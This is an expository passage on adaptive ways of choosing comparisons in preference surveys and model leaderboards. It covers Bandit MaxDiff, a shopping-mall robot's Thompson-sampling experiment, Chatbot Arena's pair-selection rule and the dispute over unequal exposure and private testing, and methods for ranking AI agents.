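Near-ties are the most informative comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model, but people may answer them less carefully. Suppose raters guess on 30% of comparisons of A with B and never on the easier comparison of A with C. The information in one answer about A and B then falls from 0.244 to 0.118, well below the 0.197 for A and C. A selection rule that ignored the guessing would still select A and B.

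A rule that only looks for unpredictable answers can do even worse, because two identical options satisfy it perfectly. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn what a person wants by asking questions. They chose questions by expected information gain, and they treated the uncertainty that this measure subtracts as the person's difficulty in answering. A good question is then one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict, like the "untested pair" in the earlier ensemble example. In simulations and a user study, the method produced easier questions and learned faster. However, it only accounts for difficulty that the choice model predicts, so it can miss cases such as two long legal arguments that are hard to compare even though one is much better.

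Some disagreement remains even among careful raters. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous language models. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to recheck samples of the votes, using search engines to check facts. Two of the students agreed with each other on 90% of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and on 79% between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Visitors agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to visitors' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors.

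These mistakes affect the estimated strengths. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of the comparisons, while the two experts preferred it in 87% and 89%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in strength between the two models is 1.5 based on the visitors' votes and 1.9 to 2.1 based on the experts'.

The other options in a set can also change a choice, as with the red and blue buses. Another example is the decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, moves some people from B to A. Adaptive rules make such effects more troublesome because they change which options appear together. A good item appears among random others early in a survey, and mostly among other good ones later. Under the multinomial logit model, this change doesn't affect the item's estimated strength, but with real respondents it might.

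### Surveys that ask for the best and the worst

MaxDiff, also called best-worst scaling, is a survey method in which respondents see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. With five items, these two choices determine the order within seven of the ten pairs, because the best item beats the other four and the middle three beat the worst.

The method becomes impractical for long lists. With 120 items, a respondent who answers 18 questions of five items each sees each item only 0.75 times on average, and asking more questions tires people. *Bandit Adaptive MaxDiff Designs for Huge Number of Items* (Fairchild, Orme and Schwartz, 2015) therefore uses Thompson sampling to choose which items the next respondent sees. Fairchild and Orme worked for Sawtooth Software, which now sells this approach as Bandit MaxDiff in its survey software. The company's staff produced most of the evidence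 for it below.

According to Sawtooth Software's *Technical Details*, the version on sale works as follows:

1. Give every item a starting record of five wins in ten imaginary comparisons.
2. When a respondent finishes, convert the answers into pairs and update each item's share of wins, $p$.
3. For the next respondent, draw a score for every item from a normal distribution with mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$, where $n$ is the average of the number of respondents and the number of times the item has appeared. Keep the items with the highest draws, for example the top 20.
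4. Add some of the items that respondents have seen least, for example ten, and spread all 30 over the questions.

Without the limit of 30 items, Thompson sampling would put the same few favourites into question after question, which Fairchild and colleagues expect would infuriate respondents.

The share of wins is a crude measure because it depends on an item's opponents. In the running example, A would win 79% of its pairs against the other four options, but only 65% against B and C alone. The more often the system groups the favourites together, the more their shares fall towards one half. The 2015 version avoided this by basing its draws on a logit model, which accounts for opponents' strength. In the version on sale, the problem affects which items people see, but the analyst can still fit a logit model to the answers afterwards.

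### What the favourites gain and the others lose

Fairchild and colleagues tested Bandit MaxDiff on simulated respondents whose preferences came from a real survey of 984 people about 120 items, which Procter & Gamble supplied. They measured the share of the true top three items that the estimates also ranked in the top three. Bandit MaxDiff reached 80% after about 140 respondents, while a standard design, which shows all items equally often, needed about 600. For the top ten, Bandit MaxDiff did as well with 300 respondents as the standard design did with 1,000. With a list of 40 items, the saving in respondents fell to about half.

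Most of this gain probably comes from exposure alone. Take 240 respondents, who did as well as 1,000 under the standard design. In the extreme case where the 20 places for high draws always go to the same 20 items, and the other 100 items share the remaining ten places equally, the number of showings would be:

| Design | Respondents | Showings of each favourite | Showings of each other item |
|---|---|---|---|
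| Standard | 1,000 | 750 | 750 |
| Standard | 240 | 180 | 180 |
| Bandit MaxDiff | 240 | 720 | 72 |

The favourites get nearly as many showings from 240 people as they would from 1,000 in a standard survey. The other items get about a tenth as many as they would in that survey, so their standard errors would be about three times as large. Even if both designs had the same number of respondents, these items' standard errors would be about 1.6 times as large. The loss of precision could be greater, since comparisons with favourites provide little information about weak items. Fairchild and colleagues scored only the top items, so they did not measure this loss.

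The method also assumes that the goal is to find what the whole population prefers, so it may neglect an item that a minority loves. In *Bandit MaxDiff*, Orme (2018) recommends running a separate exercise for each group of interest, and estimates that about 90 respondents per group would be enough. When a respondent called an item the worst, Fairchild and colleagues tried dropping it from the rest of that person's questions, but this made the results worse because people with unusual tastes removed items that most others liked.

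### When the first respondents mislead

People who answer a survey in its first hour may differ from those who answer later. To test an extreme case, Fairchild and colleagues changed the preferences of the first 50 simulated respondents so that the three best items ranked only at the 25th percentile of the list. The remaining respondents had normal preferences.

Plain Thompson sampling recovered from misleading respondents much more slowly than a version that drew ten of the 30 items with standard errors ten times as large. An item whose estimate is three standard errors below the cut-off has a 0.1% chance of clearing it in an ordinary draw, but a 38% chance with the wider errors. The modified version needed 290 respondents to match a standard design that had no misleading respondents. Orme later put the figure at 200 to 250 and said the results were worse than with a standard design before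 about 200 respondents, so a small survey could end before the method recovers.

The version on sale fills these places with the least-seen items instead, which works like the exposure floor described earlier.

### A test with real respondents

In 2017, Sawtooth Software and Procter & Gamble ran a survey of 80 items with about 2,800 people. Orme reports that 324 of them answered a Bandit MaxDiff questionnaire, 923 answered a standard one with the same number of questions, and 1,519 answered a longer standard one, which provided the ranking to predict. Answers from the 324 Bandit MaxDiff respondents predicted the order of the top ten items as well as answers from 775 people to the shorter standard questionnaire, so Bandit MaxDiff needed 58% fewer respondents.

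Fairchild and colleagues worried that respondents would find sets of well-liked items harder to answer, and that the extra errors would cancel some of the gain. The saving with human respondents was between the simulated savings for 40 and 120 items, so any extra errors seem to have been modest. But the simulations used a slightly different measure, and the human result comes from a single survey by the company that sells the method.

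Orme also describes a "boosted" version that shows the top few items twice as often as the rest within each person's questionnaire. In simulations with 120 items, it cut the number of respondents needed from about 250 to 200. Orme warns that seeing the same item in two-thirds of the questions could annoy respondents, an effect that can't be tested in a simulation.

### A talking robot in a shopping mall

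*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) reports exposure and success rates for every option in a Thompson sampling experiment with the public. The outcomes were ratings and behaviour rather than comparisons, so each conversation tested one option.

A small robot gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. At the start of each conversation, Thompson sampling picked one of six speech styles, which combined a slow, normal or fast voice with concise or detailed replies. The researchers ran the experiment separately for three definitions of success: a visitor rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with a goodbye or thanks, and a conversation of at least two turns. Each run had about 480 conversations and was meant to start with five in each style. The researchers also ran 450 conversations with styles chosen uniformly.

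These are the results when success meant a proper ending:

| Style | Showings, Thompson | Success rate | Showings, uniform | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 96 | 33% | 74 | 27% |
| Slow, detailed | 9 | 0% | 72 | 29% |
| Normal, concise | 148 | 39% | 78 | 24% |
| Normal, detailed | 105 | 36% | 76 | 43% |
| Fast, concise | 114 | 39% | 76 | 50% |
| Fast, detailed | 8 | 0% | 74 | 47% |

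The fast, detailed style failed in all five of its starting conversations, and Thompson sampling then selected it only three more times. It failed in those too, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0% to 37%. Eight conversations are too few to tell whether the style is useless or nearly as good as the leading styles.

Song and colleagues suggest that detailed replies keep a conversation from ending cleanly. The evidence is weak because it rests on 17 conversations in the two styles that always failed. The normal, detailed style did almost as well as the best style, and under uniform sampling the fast, detailed style had the second-highest success rate.

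However, most of the Thompson sampling data came from weekdays and most of the uniform sampling data from holidays, when the visitors were different. Song and colleagues consider a fair comparison difficult. If the fast, detailed style's true success rate on weekdays had been 47%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been only 0.6%. The difference in visitors is therefore probably part of the explanation.

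Visitor ratings show a similar pattern. Thompson sampling used the fast, concise style only 16 times, with a success rate of 38% (95% interval about 15% to 65%). Under uniform sampling, the same style had the highest success rate, 74%. A system that learned on weekdays and then stopped exploring could have missed the best style for holidays.

Thompson sampling also brought no visible gain in overall success. Across all six styles combined, the success rates were 57% for ratings, 36% for endings and 57% for longer conversations, compared with 58%, 37% and 58% under uniform sampling. The difference in visitors could have hidden a real gain, so these results don't show that the method failed.

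### How Chatbot Arena chose its pairs

On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Its leaderboard ranks the models by Bradley-Terry strength.

Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs where one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty about the win rate. If $n_a$ is the number of votes on pair $a$ so far and $\hat\sigma_a^2$ its estimated variance, the probability of showing the pair is proportional to

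$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a+1}}.$$

The first term is the current standard error and the second is the standard error after one more vote. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as one with 400.

Unlike Thompson sampling, this rule does not favour models that might be the best. A pair of weak models with few votes is as likely to be selected as a pair of strong models with equally few. Every pair with a positive estimated variance also has a positive chance of selection, so Chiang and colleagues can weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability.

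They tested the rule by fitting strengths to 213,576 real votes and then simulating new votes from those strengths. The rule needed 35% fewer votes than random selection to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a precision of 0.2 (4,400 instead of 6,800), but only 5% fewer to estimate the models' scores to a precision of 0.3 (16,400 instead of 17,200).

The leaderboard depends on the scores, so the smaller saving is the relevant one. It amounts to 800 votes, fewer than the site received in a day at the time. The saving is probably small because a model's score combines votes from all its pairs, so a few pairs with little data hardly affect it.

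### Unequal exposure on the leaderboard

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the site did not follow this rule in practice. Many of them worked at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They collected a sample of the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and calculated how often each model appeared. The highest share of one day's comparisons that any single model took part in was:

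| Provider | Highest daily share |
|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

If 60 models had equal chances, each would appear in 3.3% of comparisons.

A high daily share is not necessarily unfair, because the 2024 rule would also show a new model often at first, when it has no votes. Total exposure is a better test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. If the remaining 119 of the 243 models they studied were all proprietary, the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. These gaps are much smaller than those in the daily figures.

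Unequal exposure makes some scores less precise. It doesn't bias them if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but Bradley-Terry assumes that each language model has a single strength, and there is evidence against that. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of prompts about films. A language model's score therefore depends on what visitors were asking when it was on the site.

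This matters most for retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. The scores of such models can still drift, with no new votes to correct them.

Raters may change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the site to study raters' rising standards, because visitors judge many fixed versions of models over many months. If raters became stricter with every model equally, they would press "both are bad" more often, but the gaps between models could stay the same. The ranking could change if they became stricter only about certain faults.

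### Private tests

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result introduces the bias described earlier.

To measure the advantage of submitting several versions of a model to a leaderboard, researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 20 points either side, so chance could easily explain the difference. If a company tested 27 identical versions with intervals of this width, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Testing versions that really differ could produce a larger gain, but some of it would be real improvement.

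### The operators' reply and current practice

The site's operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, rejected the study's conclusions, according to The Decoder. But they welcomed the feedback in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said they planned improvements. Arena promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions before release, and to mark retired models clearly.

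Arena also argued that the bias from choosing the best version vanishes quickly. This is plausible if the published model keeps collecting votes, because the later votes did not affect which version was chosen. If a score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, the number Arena had required before listing a privately tested model, another 6,000 votes would reduce the error to about 5 points. The ranking could still be misleading on release day, when it gets the most attention.

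LayerLens' *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage* reports that the operators defended unequal sampling as necessary to give visitors good replies. Low regret conflicts with accurate estimates here again, because the site's raters are also its users.

Singh and colleagues recommended returning to the 2024 rule. Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, instead gives public models a "typically uniform" chance of selection, with some adjustments. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include a model that is not yet public. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

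Active selection saved 5% of votes in Chiang and colleagues' simulation, so the leaderboard should need few extra votes under a nearly uniform policy. Outsiders can also check such a policy more easily than a rule whose probabilities change with every vote.

### Ranking agents on a small budget

The method used to turn results into a ranking can matter more than the choice of pairs to compare. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods for ranking AI agents that perform many tasks. In each round, a method picked one task and two agents, received a noisy score for each agent, and produced a new ranking. The study used no human raters. Some scores were synthetic, and others imitated the published results of eight players, most of them AI agents, on 57 Atari games.

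The table shows each method's error in finding and ordering the top three of eight agents, where zero is perfect. The error is averaged over 10,000 rounds, so methods that improve quickly score better. The agents' rankings were similar across most synthetic tasks in the first column but often differed between tasks in the second.

| Method | Similar tasks | Varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
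| Average score, random agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Upper confidence bounds, favouring agents that may be best | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Tasks chosen to represent all the others, random agents | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Elo, random agents | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization, random agents | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

Elo, the rating system from chess, uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for ratings that put as few pairs as possible in the wrong order. Both need only data on which agent did better, so they would also work with human comparisons. The first two methods need numerical scores, which leaderboard voters do not give.

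Averaging scores worked best when tasks were similar and failed badly on Atari. Lanctot and colleagues defined the correct Atari ranking as the one that differs least from the order of the agents in each game. A large margin in a few games can raise an agent's average without improving its place in that ranking.

Elo was never the best method in the table, but it was reliable throughout. Soft Condorcet Optimization was slightly worse than Elo on the synthetic tasks but had about 40% less error on Atari. Either would be a reasonable choice when only a few comparisons can be made and nobody knows how much the tasks vary, even if the pairs are chosen at random.

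The experiment provides less evidence about active selection, because most of the methods picked agents at random. The method based on upper confidence bounds chose agents adaptively, but it performed about as well as simple averaging in the top-three tests, including on Atari, where both failed. Choosing tasks helped more, and when the tasks varied, the method that picked a representative subset had the lowest error. Nash averaging, which concentrates on the tasks where agents do worst, had an error of 0.285 on the same data. Lanctot and colleagues leave to future work methods that select comparisons by their uncertainty, as Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule does.
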